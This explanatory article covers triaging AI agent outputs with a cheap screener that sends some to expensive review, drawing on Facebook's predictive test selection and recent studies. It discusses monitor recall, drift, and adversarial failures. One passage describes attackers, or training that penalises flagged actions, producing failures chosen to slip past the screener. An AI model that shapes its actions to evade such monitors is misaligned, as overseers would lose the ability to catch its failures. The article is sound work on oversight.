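# Using a cheap classifier to decide which AI outputs get expensive review: recall guarantees and where they fail

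## Why only some AI outputs can be reviewed, and what triage has to achieve

Organisations triage AI outputs when their systems produce more than anyone can inspect. A cheap classifier, the *screener*, scores every output, and the score determines whether the output goes to *review*, an expensive check by a person or an automated process. The remaining outputs go through without review. A *failure* is an output that a correct review would have stopped or changed. *Recall*, the share of all failures that the screener sends to review, measures how well triage works.

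### Why output outgrows review

Most of the evidence on review comes from software. A programmer, or an AI system working for one, submits a change as a pull request, and a colleague reads it before it joins the shared codebase. AI agents, which carry out tasks by running commands, editing files and calling other programs, also leave long records of actions that may need checking. According to the news report *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents revealing misalignment risks*, OpenAI's internal monitor processed tens of millions of coding-agent records in about five months and escalated roughly 1,000 conversations to people, many of them triggered by OpenAI's own attack exercises. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same problem with plain answers, where assistants answer questions about documents faster than people can check the answers before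 users see them.

Review usually takes both time and money. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company. The median respondent spent 6 to 10 hours a week on code review. Of those who could compare with the time before AI-assisted coding, 56% said keeping up with the review volume had become harder, and 22% disagreed.

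Creating a pull request now takes much less work than reviewing one, so reviewers fall behind. *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* (Lamb, 2026) describes this problem from the maintainer's side of Apache DataFusion, an open-source project. One account opened 12 pull requests in under three hours, and the project went from about 300 open pull requests in the summer to 500 by mid-October. Large companies have backlogs too. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) mentions groups with thousands of changes waiting.

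*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) provides the broadest measurement, comparing several hundred firms before and after they adopted coding agents. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) reports figures from the November version of that paper. Pull requests rose 35.7% and the time from submission to approval rose 56.1%, while finished work rose only 13.7%, an effect of borderline significance. Firms responded by shifting people to review, and review labour rose 43.4%. But 82.8% of reviews came from someone who already knew the code, so Woodruff plausibly argues that a firm can't remove the bottleneck just by hiring.

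AI already does some of the reviewing, but Newman and colleagues found no link between using it for review and having less difficulty with the volume. People who used it reported slightly more difficulty, perhaps because overloaded reviewers are more likely to turn to it. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) raises a second problem, which is what independent evidence remains when one model writes a change and another approves it. It also points out that making a person read every line limits the agents' output to human reading speed, and it recommends making the depth of review depend on risk.

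Thorough automated review is also expensive. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that reviewing a pull request costs $15–25 and takes about 20 minutes on average. Anthropic pays for this on nearly all its own pull requests, but paying for it on every action of every agent would be much harder.

### A day of 100,000 actions

Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions a day, of which 100 are failures. The company can review 5,000 actions a day. It reviews the 4,000 that the screener flags and keeps the other 1,000 reviews for *audits*, meaning reviews of a random sample of the actions that the screener passed. The flagged actions include 95 of the 100 failures.

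| | Failure | Harmless | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Screener sends to review | 95 | 3,905 | 4,000 |
| Screener passes | 5 | 95,995 | 96,000 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Recall is 95 out of 100, or 95%. The five failures in the second row are *misses*, which the screener lets pass without review. The 3,905 harmless actions in the first row are *false positives*, and the false positive rate is their share of all harmless actions, about 3.9%. The *selection rate*, the share of all outputs that the screener sends to review, is 4%. *Prevalence*, the share of all outputs that are failures, is 0.1%.

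A reviewer working through the flagged actions finds a failure about once in 42, which is very good for a screener. At that rate, 4,000 reviews find about 95 failures, while 4,000 reviews picked at random would catch four on average, because random selection has an expected recall equal to its selection rate. Reviewing every action briefly would not help, since spreading the effort of 5,000 reviews over all the actions would cut a 20-minute check to one minute.

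A screener can beat random selection only because failures correlate with features that are easy to measure, such as the size of a code change. In Anthropic's own use, automated review produced findings on 84% of pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines and on 31% of those with fewer than 50. But size alone would make a bad screener. One change the review flagged as critical was a single line that looked routine but would have broken authentication for a production service.

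In practice, the company could not fill in the table's second row, which contains the number that matters most for recall. It learns the first row by doing the reviews, but it sees only the part of the second that audits turn up. If it audits 1,000 of the 96,000 passed actions a day, and five of those 96,000 are misses, it will find a miss about once every 19 days.

### Why accuracy is the wrong measure

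Accuracy is the share of all outputs that a classifier sorts correctly. The screener in the table correctly sorts 95 failures and 95,995 harmless actions out of 100,000 outputs, so its accuracy is 96.1%. A program that passes everything would sort all 99,900 harmless actions correctly and miss all 100 failures, giving it a higher accuracy of 99.9% but a recall of zero.

The useless program that flags nothing scores higher on accuracy because accuracy counts false positives and misses equally, and at a prevalence of 0.1% there are 999 harmless outputs for every harmful one. Any screener that flags more than a handful of the harmless outputs will score lower.

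Real screeners show the same reversal. In *Jev-LiteMAS*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) used a cheap decision model called Jev to screen the intermediate work of AI agents and send what it flagged to a large language model for review. They injected errors into some of the work and compared Jev with a small language model in the same role. On programming tasks, Jev caught 91.3% of the corrupted cases and flagged 6.7% of the clean ones, while the small model caught 44.7% and flagged 0.7%. If each screened the 100,000 actions at these rates, the small model would be 99.3% accurate and Jev 93.3%, but the small model would miss more than half of the failures.

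Sending every output to review gives a recall of 100%, so a recall figure is meaningful only alongside a selection rate. Triage has to achieve the highest recall possible at a selection rate that the reviewers can sustain. It also has to provide some reason to believe the recall figure.

The review budget can also limit recall. Park and colleagues measure the share of wrong answers left unreviewed, which is one minus recall. Their main test has 360 wrong answers and 144 reviews, so even a perfect ranking leaves 60% of the wrong answers unreviewed. In the running example, the budget allows 40 flagged outputs for every failure, so a perfect ranking could include every failure.

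Their results also show that recall measures whether wrong answers are sent to review, not whether they are corrected. Two ways of ranking the answers left almost the same share of wrong answers unreviewed, 60.5% and 60.0%. But one of them favoured errors that could be corrected from the available evidence, and 71.6% of the wrong answers remained after repairs, compared with 88.1% for the ranking by risk alone. The test used artificial errors and fixed repair rules, so the sizes of these effects won't transfer to a live queue, but the distinction between reviewing an error and correcting it will.

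### What triage costs

Every output goes through the screener and only the selected ones go on to review, so the expected cost is

cost per output = screening cost + selection rate × review cost.

Wang and colleagues use this formula and also break down the selection rate. With prevalence *p*, recall *r* and false positive rate *f*,

selection rate = *p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × *f*.

In the running example, the share of outputs sent to review is 0.001 × 0.95 + 0.999 × 0.039, or about 4%. Almost all of these are false positives, because failures are rare.

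This estimate assumes that a review costs $20, the middle of Anthropic's range, and that screening an action costs one cent. The review price is probably high, because a pull request is bigger than a single agent action. The screening price is well above the fees Wang and colleagues report for Jev, which are less than a tenth of a cent per task, though an action with a long history would cost more to score. Triage then costs $0.01 + 0.04 × $20 = $0.81 per action, or $81,000 a day, compared with $2 million for reviewing everything. The 1,000 audits add $20,000 to the triage bill.

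Screening accounts for $1,000 of that $81,000, so a more expensive screener can lower the total cost. One that cost ten times as much and held recall at 95% while selecting 3% of actions would bring the total down to $0.70 per action.

Small differences in the false positive rate also determine whether a plan fits its review capacity. On mathematics problems, Jev caught 95.3% of the injected errors and flagged 4.0% of clean cases. In the running example, that would mean about 4,090 flagged actions a day, slightly over the 4,000 slots. At its rates on programming tasks, the figure would be about 6,750, more than the company's whole review capacity. Wang and colleagues drew 150 tasks from each benchmark, so the gap between the two false positive rates reflects a difference of only four tasks, and planning review capacity requires a much larger sample.

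The formula doesn't include the cost of a miss. The cheapest screener is therefore again one that passes every output without review, so an operator has to set the recall requirement separately and then look for the cheapest way to meet it.

### When a recall figure can be used

A recall of 95% is measured on outputs that somebody has already checked. Applying it to future outputs requires an assumption about how they relate to the checked ones, and there are three cases to distinguish.

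In the easiest case, new outputs and new failures come from the same mix as the ones used to measure recall. The measured recall then applies to the new outputs, apart from sampling error. A *certificate* accounts for that error. It is a lower confidence bound on recall, computed from data that nobody used to build or tune the screener. A certificate of 90%, for example, allows for the chance that the sample made the screener look better than it is, but not for a change in the outputs.

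*Drift* is a change in the outputs or the failures that nobody made in order to evade the screener. It may occur when a company switches to a new model or gives its agents a new tool. Lamb reports that the number of accounts opening their first pull request at DataFusion each month more than tripled between June and October, so a screener trained on the spring's contributors would have faced a different mix of contributors by autumn. Suppose that in the running example a new tool adds 20 failures a day of a kind the screener has never seen, and that it flags them no more often than any other action. Recall drops from 95% to about 80%. The selection rate stays at 4% and the reviewers find as many failures as before, so they can't detect the drop from their daily work.

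*Adversarial failures* are worse, because an attacker or an optimisation process selects them for getting past the screener. This can happen without ill will, since training an agent with a penalty for flagged actions can favour failures that escape the flag. Suppose an attacker discovers what one of the five daily misses looks like and produces 100 more like it. The screener still catches its 95, but now out of 200, so recall falls to 47.5%. With 1,000 copies, it would fall below 9%. The original measurement was correct, but it averaged over the failures that happened to occur, so it offers no protection against an attacker who uses only the ones that get through. Injected errors like those Wang and colleagues used do not test for this, even though their tables label those runs as attacks, because nobody chose the errors for their ability to get past Jev.

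The model for this kind of triage comes from software testing. Facebook's predictive test selection uses a classifier trained on past test results to decide which tests to run on a code change, and every test that runs leaves a recorded pass or fail to learn from. Facebook also reports what share of failures the smaller set of tests still catches. Anyone who lets AI outputs through unreviewed would need the same kind of figure.

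## How Facebook's predictive test selection works and what it guarantees

Facebook keeps the code for its mobile apps and backend services in a single repository. Engineers submit tens of thousands of changes a week to the mobile code, and each change could affect around ten thousand automated tests, too many to run every time. *Predictive Test Selection* (Machalica, Samylkin and colleagues, 2018) describes the classifier Facebook built to choose among them. Each score is for one code change paired with one test. Running the test corresponds to review, and the failures to catch are tests that fail because of the change.

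### The tests that a change could break

Facebook previously chose tests by following build dependencies from the edited files to every test that relies on those files, directly or through other code. Its build system records what each piece of code depends on and stops code from using anything it has not declared, so this method finds every test that the change could break.

The rule also selects many tests that the change doesn't break. When an engineer edits a low-level library that every app uses, the rule selects the tests of every app. Facebook's *Predictive test selection*, a post on the company's engineering blog, reports that the rule selected an average of up to a quarter of all available tests for each change to the mobile code. Almost 99.9% of the selected tests passed, so the prevalence of failures was about 0.1%, the same as in the running example of 100,000 agent actions.

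The classifier chooses only among these dependent tests. It can leave out a test that would have failed, which the build rule never does.

### From features to a set of tests

No code change is quite like an earlier one, so the classifier uses features of the change and the test. The final model has six. Two describe the change: the extensions of the edited files, which indicate the programming language, and how often engineers changed those files in the last 3, 14 and 56 days. Three describe the test: its failure rates over the last 7, 14, 28 and 56 days, the project it belongs to, and the number of test cases it contains. The sixth is the shortest distance in the dependency graph between an edited file and the test.

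Machalica and colleagues evaluated the model with and without each feature, comparing the share of tests it had to select to catch 90% of failures. Failure history helped most. Without it the model needed about 37% more tests, and without the distance feature about 23% more. The team dropped two equally plausible features that made the model much worse, the number of distinct authors of the edited files and the number of words shared between those files' paths and the test's path. Most AI outputs have no dependency graph, so not all of the useful features will transfer.

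The classifier is a gradient-boosted tree model, which adds up many small decision trees, each trained to reduce the error left by the earlier ones. It trains quickly and handles data in which passes outnumber failures by several orders of magnitude. Facebook trains it on test outcomes from the past three months, holding out the most recent week. The model then gives each pair a score between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely the test is to fail.

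For each change, Facebook runs every test that meets either of two cutoffs. The score cutoff selects every test that scores at or above a set threshold. The count cutoff selects a fixed number of the highest-scoring tests, however low their scores are.

The system needs both a score threshold and a count cutoff because some faulty changes have no high-scoring tests. A threshold low enough to catch those changes would also select tests that are very unlikely to fail for every other change. A count cutoff gives each change some testing and keeps the number of tests predictable, but it misses many failures when one change breaks hundreds of tests. Catching most of those failures would take a cutoff so high that the system would run every dependent test for many changes.

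### Test recall and change recall

For a code change *d*, let Dep(*d*) be its dependent tests, S(*d*) the tests that the system selects, and F(*d*) the tests that would fail if all of them ran. Machalica and colleagues define three measures, with sums over all the changes in a set:

test recall = Σ |S(*d*) ∩ F(*d*)| / Σ |F(*d*)|

change recall = (number of changes where S(*d*) ∩ F(*d*) is not empty) / (number of changes where F(*d*) is not empty)

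selection rate = Σ |S(*d*)| / Σ |Dep(*d*)|

Test recall is the share of individual test failures that the system catches, which corresponds to the 95% in the running example. Change recall is the share of faulty changes that it catches. A change is faulty if it breaks at least one test, and the system catches it by running at least one of the tests it breaks. One is enough because a single failing test blocks the change and sends it back to its author.

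Facebook chose the score cutoff to give a test recall above 95% and the count cutoff to give a change recall above 99.9%, which required 230 tests per change. The score cutoff alone would have selected under a quarter of the dependent tests, and the two together select under a third. Compared with the build rule, the system cut test executions by a factor of three and the number of machines used to test changes by a factor of two. The number of machines fell by less, possibly because some of the work, such as compiling the code, doesn't shrink in proportion to the number of tests.

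Change recall can differ even when test recall is the same. Suppose three faulty changes break 12, 7 and 1 tests, for a total of 20 failures. If the system misses one of the 12, test recall is 95% (19 of 20) and change recall is 100%. If it instead misses the only test that the third change breaks, test recall is still 95%, but change recall drops to 67% (2 of 3).

Change recall is usually the higher of the two because faulty changes often break several tests. If a change breaks *k* tests and the system catches each with probability *r*, independently of the others, the probability of catching the change is

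1 − (1 − *r*)^*k*.

At *r* = 95%, this gives 95% for a change that breaks one test, 99.75% for two and 99.99% for three.

*Speculative Testing at Google with Transition Prediction* (Kondareddy, Azad and colleagues, 2025) found that running a random 25% of tests, without a classifier, caught 56% of breaking changes. Random selection at that rate catches only a quarter of individual failures on average, but a breaking change is caught if any one of the tests it breaks is run. If every breaking change broke exactly three tests, the expected share caught would be 1 − 0.75³, or about 58%.

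But the formula assumes misses are independent, and they tend to be correlated. The tests that one change breaks often exercise the same code, so they can have similar features and scores, and the classifier may miss all of them. If that happens on one faulty change in 50, change recall can't exceed 98%, however many tests those changes break. Facebook's model scores each test separately and can't account for overlap between tests. Machalica and colleagues list accounting for it as future work.

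Facebook measured its 99.9% change recall by directly counting the faulty changes it caught, so the figure doesn't rest on the independence assumption. It does depend on Facebook's code and tests, so another organisation that measures a test recall of 95% can't infer a change recall of 99.9%. The two highest-scoring tests for each change caught about 70% of faulty changes, and reaching 99.9% took another 228 tests per change.

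In the running example, each failure is a single action with no second test to catch it, so recall stays at 95%. The example also assumes a much better screener than Facebook's. At the same prevalence, Facebook had to select up to a quarter of the tests to reach a test recall of 95%. A screener of that quality would send up to 25,000 of the 100,000 actions to review, five times what the company can handle.

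### Measuring what the system misses

If Facebook ran only the selected tests, it couldn't calculate recall, for the same reason that the company in the running example can't fill in the second row of its table. So it also performs *learning test runs*, in which it takes a random sample of changes and runs every dependent test on each, including tests the classifier would have skipped. For these changes, Facebook knows F(*d*) and can compare it with the tests the classifier would have selected.

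The learning runs also supply the training data. A classifier trained only on the tests it had selected would get no evidence about the rest, so a type of failure it scored too low could go undetected for a long time.

The sample covers nearly a quarter of all submitted changes. Facebook can take a sample this large because it runs the tests at off-peak hours, when its machines would otherwise be mostly idle, and developers never see the results. Human reviewers don't have similar spare capacity. In the running example, reviewing a random quarter of the actions would take 25,000 reviews a day, but the company has only 1,000 for audits.

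Every week, an automated process trains a new model with the latest data and checks it before release. A typical condition is that the model reaches a test recall of 90% while selecting under 30% of dependent tests, with the count cutoff at zero. If the new model meets the conditions, it replaces the old one. Otherwise, the process notifies the responsible engineer, who has to find out what went wrong.

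Facebook also has a later stage of testing that doesn't depend on the classifier. Every few hours it runs all tests on the latest version of the shared code, and it prepares app releases only from versions that pass. If the classifier misses a failing test, developers find out later and may have to work out which of several changes caused the problem, but the bug doesn't reach users. Even perfect selection wouldn't make this stage unnecessary, because two changes can pass separately and fail together. The stage catches significantly more faults from such combinations than faults the classifier missed.

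The later stage makes a test recall of 95% much easier to accept. Such a stage would help less if an AI agent had already deleted a customer's data.

### How flaky tests inflate recall

A *flaky* test can pass on one run and fail on the next with no change to the code, for example because it depends on timing or random numbers. To separate flaky failures from real ones, Facebook reruns each failing test in a learning run until it passes or has failed ten times, and counts the failure as real only if every attempt fails. Under this rule, flaky failures outnumbered real ones by about four to one.

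To test what would happen without the reruns, Machalica and colleagues trained a second model on labels that counted flaky failures as failures. At a selection rate of 0.15, it caught about 90% of all failures, real and flaky together, but only about 70% of the real ones. A team without the reruns would have seen only the first figure and expected to miss about 10% of failures, when it was missing about 30% of the real ones.

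The four-to-one ratio of flaky to real failures explains how the gap could get so large. If it held in the evaluation data, the model must have caught about 95% of the flaky failures, since (0.70 + 4 × 0.95) / 5 = 0.90. The model had mostly learned to predict which tests were unreliable, which raised the combined figure. Cleaning the labels improved the measurement and also the model, which caught more real failures at every selection rate when trained on the cleaned labels.

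Ten attempts won't remove all the noise. A test that fails at random 90% of the time has a 35% chance of failing ten times in a row, so Facebook would often count it as a real failure. Immediate reruns can also repeat the same error. Kondareddy and colleagues describe a case at Google where a compiler occasionally produces a bad file and the build system stores it for reuse, so every rerun fails until the stored copy expires. Google therefore reruns suspected breakages later as well, and waits a week before labeling its training data.

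### What the guarantee covers

Machalica and colleagues write that their system guarantees a test recall above 95% and a change recall above 99.9%. Both figures are point estimates from one recent week's learning runs, with no confidence bound, so they are not guarantees in the statistical sense. Facebook assumes that they will hold for the next week.

The lack of a bound matters most for change recall, because it depends on so few misses. If the week's sample contained 1,000 faulty changes, a change recall of 99.9% would mean one missed change. Two more misses could easily happen by chance and would reduce recall to 99.7%.

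A smaller problem is that Facebook holds the most recent week of data out of training but uses it both to choose the cutoffs and to measure their recall. Choosing cutoffs that did well on that week tends to make the measured recall slightly too high. The effect is probably small with only two cutoffs and a large sample, but it is another reason the figures aren't a guarantee.

The assumption about the next week is harder to check in advance. Machalica and colleagues say that one week of outcomes can't guarantee performance for much longer than that, so they retrain the model weekly. They also report that their estimates closely match production results. But the release check uses only past data. If engineers start a large new project on Monday, the model that passed the check wasn't trained on any of its code, and Facebook will learn how well the model handles that code only from that week's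 learning runs.

Both recall figures count test failures, so a bug that no test detects doesn't affect either of them. The blog post instead states the requirement as predicting more than 95% of test outcomes correctly. That is a much weaker guarantee because it measures accuracy, and a program that always predicted a pass would easily meet it.

Despite these limits, Facebook's figures are unusually well supported. They come from a large random sample with complete outcomes, Facebook updates them every week, and the reruns remove most of the false failures. Few organisations that screen AI outputs could match any of this.

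### Later test-selection systems

Several companies have since published similar systems. Kondareddy and colleagues describe Google's, which looks for newly broken tests after a change has been merged into the shared code. *Practical Pipeline-Aware Regression Test Optimization for Continuous Integration* (Schwendner, Knoche and colleagues, 2025) evaluates a system for BMW's driving software on 20 weeks of test results. *Targeted Test Selection Approach in Continuous Integration* (Plyusnin, Antonov and colleagues, 2025) describes one at T-Technologies that selects slow tests of an app's user interface.

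| System | What it has to catch | Tests run | Share caught |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Facebook (Machalica and colleagues) | Failing tests | under 33% of dependent tests | over 95% |
| Facebook (Machalica and colleagues) | Faulty changes | under 33% of dependent tests | over 99.9% |
| Google (Kondareddy and colleagues) | Breaking changes | 25% of affected tests | 85% |
| BMW (Schwendner and colleagues) | Tests whose result really changes | half of test time | 87% |
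| T-Technologies (Plyusnin and colleagues) | Failing tests | 15% of all tests | 95% |
| T-Technologies (Plyusnin and colleagues) | Failing tests | 0.8% of all tests | 26% |

The percentages in the third column have different bases. Facebook's build rule first removes at least three quarters of the tests on average, so a third of the remainder is about 8% of all tests. T-Technologies' percentage is a share of the full set.

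The last two rows describe the same system. Plyusnin and colleagues put the 95% in their summary, but the company normally runs at most 50 tests per change, the 0.8% setting, because it is faster. A test run takes about 7 minutes at that setting, compared with 36 minutes at 15% and more than three hours for the full set. A nightly run of all tests picks up what the system missed.

In Facebook's results, recall was lower in production than on historical data, especially when few tests were selected. With 15% of tests selected, the model caught 97% of failures on historical data and 95% in production. With 0.8% selected, it caught 60% on historical data and 26% in production. Some of that drop may come from rules that Facebook applies after scoring to exclude unstable tests and tests in modules far from the change. An operator would have to include such rules when measuring recall, because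 failures in the excluded tests are also missed.

Google also accepts a lower recall because full test runs follow. Its selective runs start about every 20 minutes and cut the median time to detect a breakage from 107 minutes to 37. Kondareddy and colleagues warn that their model's scores aren't probabilities, and they select a fixed number of top-ranked tests instead of using a score threshold. They got better results with three weeks of training data than with shorter or longer periods, perhaps because old breakages are little help in predicting new ones.

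BMW had to define failure differently for the tests that run after a change is merged into the shared code. In that stage 58% of tests fail, many because of old problems, so developers learn little from a failure alone. Schwendner and colleagues therefore look for tests whose result changes, excluding flaky ones. If their system skips an important test in one cycle, it may select it in the next, and it found 99.8% of the relevant changes in test results within five cycles. By contrast, a screener has only one chance to catch an agent action that takes effect at once. Before changes are merged, BMW also runs one set of tests without selection, as a fail-safe.

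These companies don't agree on the best type of model. BMW's system uses reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards for selecting useful tests. *Evaluating Machine Learning-Based Test Case Prioritization in the Real World* (Son, An and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 methods on eight months of data from SAP's HANA database. It scored them by APFD, which is higher when failing tests come earlier and is about 0.5 for a random order. The best method was a gradient-boosted model, the same type that Facebook uses, which scored 0.815 and took about a second to retrain from scratch. The best reinforcement learning method scored 0.750 and took almost nine minutes to retrain. Running the slowest tests first scored 0.747.

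On other data, even the gradient-boosted models may not be worth their added complexity. Reale, di Nitto and colleagues (2026), in *DANTE*, argue that simple rules, such as running recently failed tests first, often beat machine learning, which does worse when new changes differ from the training data. Their method adapts such rules to each project's history without any training, and it outperformed the learned models they tried on more than 21,000 builds of nine Java projects. Son and colleagues did not include a rule based on recent failures among their simple baselines, so their results don't show whether learned models would beat one. An operator should at least compare a new screener with a rule of this kind before adopting anything more complicated.

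All the learned systems above need a record of past failures. *Predictive Test Optimization Without Historical Failure Data* (Jungwirth, Nömmer et al., 2026) studies what to do without one. When programmers edit code, they often edit the related tests in the same change. The team used these joint edits as labels to train a model to match tests to code, without any test results. They compared it with a failure-trained model at BMW, at the software company behind Teamscale, and on GitLab's open-source code.

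The model without failure data did nearly as well as the one that learned from failures, with an APFD of 0.91, 0.88 and 0.86 on the three projects against 0.96, 0.93 and 0.98. Running recently failed tests first scored between 0.76 and 0.85, so learning did improve the ordering in this comparison. The failure-trained model needed five weeks of cleaned data at BMW and Teamscale to match the model without failure data, and one week at GitLab. However, APFD measures the order of the tests, and a good order doesn't ensure high recall at any particular selection rate.

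Even when a company has plenty of failure history, a test's own record can't help predict its first recorded failure. In the evaluation, 39% of the failing tests had never failed before in the recorded period. The model that learned from joint edits had most of its advantage on these tests. It was also less sensitive to wrong labels, and it outperformed the failure-trained model at BMW and Teamscale when the team randomly flipped more than 10% of the labels.

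The substitute labels, which come from joint edits, underrepresent tests that programmers rarely change. At BMW, these include the acceptance tests, which check fixed safety requirements. When the team added them to the evaluation, the model trained on test failures did clearly better than the model trained on joint edits. On two BMW changes, the joint-edit model did worse than random order. In both cases, the failing test covered a large part of the code and had not changed during the study.

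## Defining failures and recall for AI outputs

Facebook started with a usable definition of failure, because a test either passes or fails. A company that screens AI outputs has to write its own definition before it trains a screener. The choice matters because the same screener, on the same day's outputs, can have a recall of 95% under one definition and below 40% under another.

### Actions, sessions and incidents

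The running example counts single actions. The company could instead count *sessions*, meaning everything an agent does on one task, or *incidents*, meaning all the failures that share one cause. Suppose the 100,000 daily actions come in 2,000 sessions of 50 actions each, and the 100 failures have these causes:

| Cause | Incidents | Sessions with a failure | Failed actions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
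| Two leaked passwords, each misused in five sessions | 2 | 10 | 70 |
| One wrong discount, given to 25 customers | 1 | 25 | 25 |
| Five unrelated mistakes | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 8 | 40 | 100 |

A session or an incident counts as caught if the screener flags at least one of its failed actions. The screener misses five actions, and recall on sessions and incidents depends on which five:

| The five misses | Recall on actions | Recall on sessions | Recall on incidents |
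|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Misuses of a password | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong discounts | 95% | 87.5% | 100% |
| The five unrelated mistakes | 95% | 87.5% | 37.5% |

The last row is quite plausible, because a classifier trained on past outcomes learns most from recurring failures and is likely to miss one-off mistakes. At Facebook, recall was higher for whole changes than for single tests, but for AI outputs, measuring recall over the larger unit can lower it.

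Counting by incident also assumes that one catch is enough, as it is for Facebook's code changes. But a reviewer who stops the sixth misuse of a password hasn't undone the first five. The company should count an incident as caught only if the flagged action comes before the serious harm, and should tell reviewers to look for the incident's other actions.

Recall would be nearly meaningless under a looser rule that counted a session as caught if the screener flagged anything in it. If the 4,000 flags fell on actions at random, about 87% of sessions would contain at least one, so a screener with no skill would have a session recall of about 87%.

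*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) gives another example of misleading recall. It tested a simulated customer-support desk, with 100 correct runs and 300 runs that each contained one inserted fault. Four of the six fault types left the agent's final reply unchanged, for example when the agent issued a refund without first checking that the customer was eligible. A language model that read only the request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of these faults, depending on the type. It flagged the matching correct runs just as often because the text it read was identical, so its recall on these faults equaled its false positive rate.

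When Mohammadi gave the same model every step and told it to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 correct runs. But it was still poor at checking the reply. The inserted faults included four different invented promises to the customer, and the model flagged one every time but the other three only once in 42 runs. A company should therefore list the kinds of failure it cares about and check that the screener's input contains evidence of each.

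The same experiment shows why the definition has to specify whether a skipped step is a failure. In 125 of the 200 runs, the customer still got the correct refund or referral. A company that judges only results would count the model's flags on those runs as false positives, while one that must prove it followed a procedure would count them as true positives.

Sometimes the available records determine the unit of analysis. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses outside customers' agents one tool call at a time because the company can't reliably link their separate requests into sessions. It can follow whole sessions for its own coding agent, Claude Code. A company that runs its own agents should record a session identifier from the start, since it may be impossible to reconstruct later.

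### Weighting failures by harm

Plain recall counts a misaddressed email and a deleted database as one failure each. Weighted recall gives each failure a weight, such as its expected cost:

weighted recall = total weight of failures sent to review / total weight of all failures.

If the 95 failures the screener catches would cost $100 each and the five it misses would cost $10,000 each, recall is 95% but weighted recall is $9,500 / $59,500, or 16%. The five missed failures carry 84% of the weight, so any estimate from a sample will depend heavily on whether the sample includes them. It is often easier to sort failures into a few severity classes and set a recall requirement for each.

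The weight should also reflect whether review can still prevent the harm. If a reviewer reads an agent's email an hour after it was sent, the review may limit the damage and will supply a label for training, but it can't stop the email. Anthropic had its model Claude classify about a million tool calls, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. At that rate, the company in the running example would have 800 irreversible actions a day. It could hold all of them for review using a fifth of its 4,000 slots for flagged actions, and the screener's recall would no longer matter for those actions. However, the threshold for flagging everything else would have to rise. The 0.8% also comes from judging each call in isolation, and a series of reversible calls can have a combined effect that is irreversible.

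Park and colleagues combine these considerations in one score:

review value = probability of being wrong × repairability × severity / review cost.

Their test used 120 facts from two public datasets, one of financial questions and one of scientific claims. From these they made 720 answers, half of them wrong. The wrong answers contained five kinds of error, from a changed number to a claim with an overstated scope. They assigned each kind a repairability and a severity, and treated all reviews as equally expensive. Ranking by review value left fewer wrong answers after repairs than ranking by risk alone. It sent about 102 repairable errors to review, while ranking by risk sent about 43.

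That gain meant leaving more of the serious errors unreviewed. In one run that the team broke down by error type, the review-value ranking sent nearly all the changed numbers to review but none of the overstated claims, which are harder to repair but twice as severe. Weighted by severity, the share of error left unreviewed rose from 55% to 67%. The gain also depends on repairability scores that the team set by hand, and raising the two numbers behind each score by 0.2 erased it.

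Park and colleagues give no credit for blocking an answer that the reviewer can't repair. Blocking is often the main purpose of reviewing agent actions, so a company that applies the formula to them should replace repairability with the probability that a review arrives in time to stop the action. It should also keep reporting plain recall, because poorly chosen weights can hide a whole class of misses.

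### Recall and the residual failure rate

The *residual failure rate* is the share of failures among the outputs that passed without review. With prevalence *p*, recall *r* and selection rate *s*,

residual failure rate = *p* × (1 − *r*) / (1 − *s*).

When failures are rare, this number is low whatever the screener does:

| Screener | Failures passed | Outputs passed | Residual failure rate | Recall |
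|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Running example | 5 | 96,000 | 0.005% | 95% |
| Catches half the failures | 50 | 96,000 | 0.052% | 50% |
| Flags 4,000 actions at random | 96 | 96,000 | 0.1% | 4% |
| Flags nothing | 100 | 100,000 | 0.1% | 0% |

A company that promised its customers that 99.9% of unreviewed actions were sound could keep the promise without a screener.

Lawyers have argued about this for years in e-discovery, where a party to a lawsuit searches a large collection of documents for the ones it must hand over. *Elusion* is the fraction of unreviewed documents that are relevant. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) describes a common test in which the party draws a random sample of the unreviewed documents and ends the search if none is relevant. If 1 in 1,000 AI outputs is a failure and 1,000 are audited each day, a screener that flags nothing would pass this test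 on 37% of days.

The residual failure rate is still the right number for someone relying on an unreviewed output, because it is the probability that the output is bad. It can also change when recall does not. If prevalence rose tenfold while recall and the selection rate stayed the same, misses would rise from 5 to 50 a day, and the residual failure rate would also rise tenfold. A company should report both numbers along with the prevalence, which it needs to convert one into the other.

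### Guarantees on accepted outputs

Many statistical guarantees for language models limit the error rate among the outputs a system accepts. In triage, the accepted outputs are the ones that pass without review, so these guarantees limit the residual failure rate.

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, apply the idea to models that judge which of two answers is better. A cheap judge decides when it is confident enough and otherwise hands the case to a stronger one, and if no judge is confident, the system gives no verdict. For a chosen error limit α, the method guarantees that

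P(judge agrees with people | judge gives a verdict) ≥ 1 − α,

except for a small, chosen probability that the calibration sample was misleading. On one set of chatbot answers, the judges agreed with people more than 80% of the time while giving a verdict on 79% of cases. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, limit the same kind of error rate by a different method, and with a limit of 10% they measured errors of 9.7% to 9.9%.

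Similar guarantees cover outputs that go straight into use. *Conformal Alignment* (Gui, Jin and Ren, 2024) selects outputs, such as radiology reports, that doctors could use without a further check, and limits the expected share of bad outputs among those selected. It also measures *power*, the share of good outputs that the method selects. Power is different from recall, and indicates how much expert time the method saves. *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) bounds the error rate among released outputs at every point in time, for a model that continues to train after deployment.

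None of these guarantees bounds the share of failures that reach review. An error limit α on the passed outputs does imply a minimum recall,

*r* ≥ 1 − α × (1 − *s*) / *p*,

but with a limit of 10% and the numbers of the running example, the right-hand side is far below zero, so the bound carries no information. To imply a recall of 95%, α would have to be about 0.005%.

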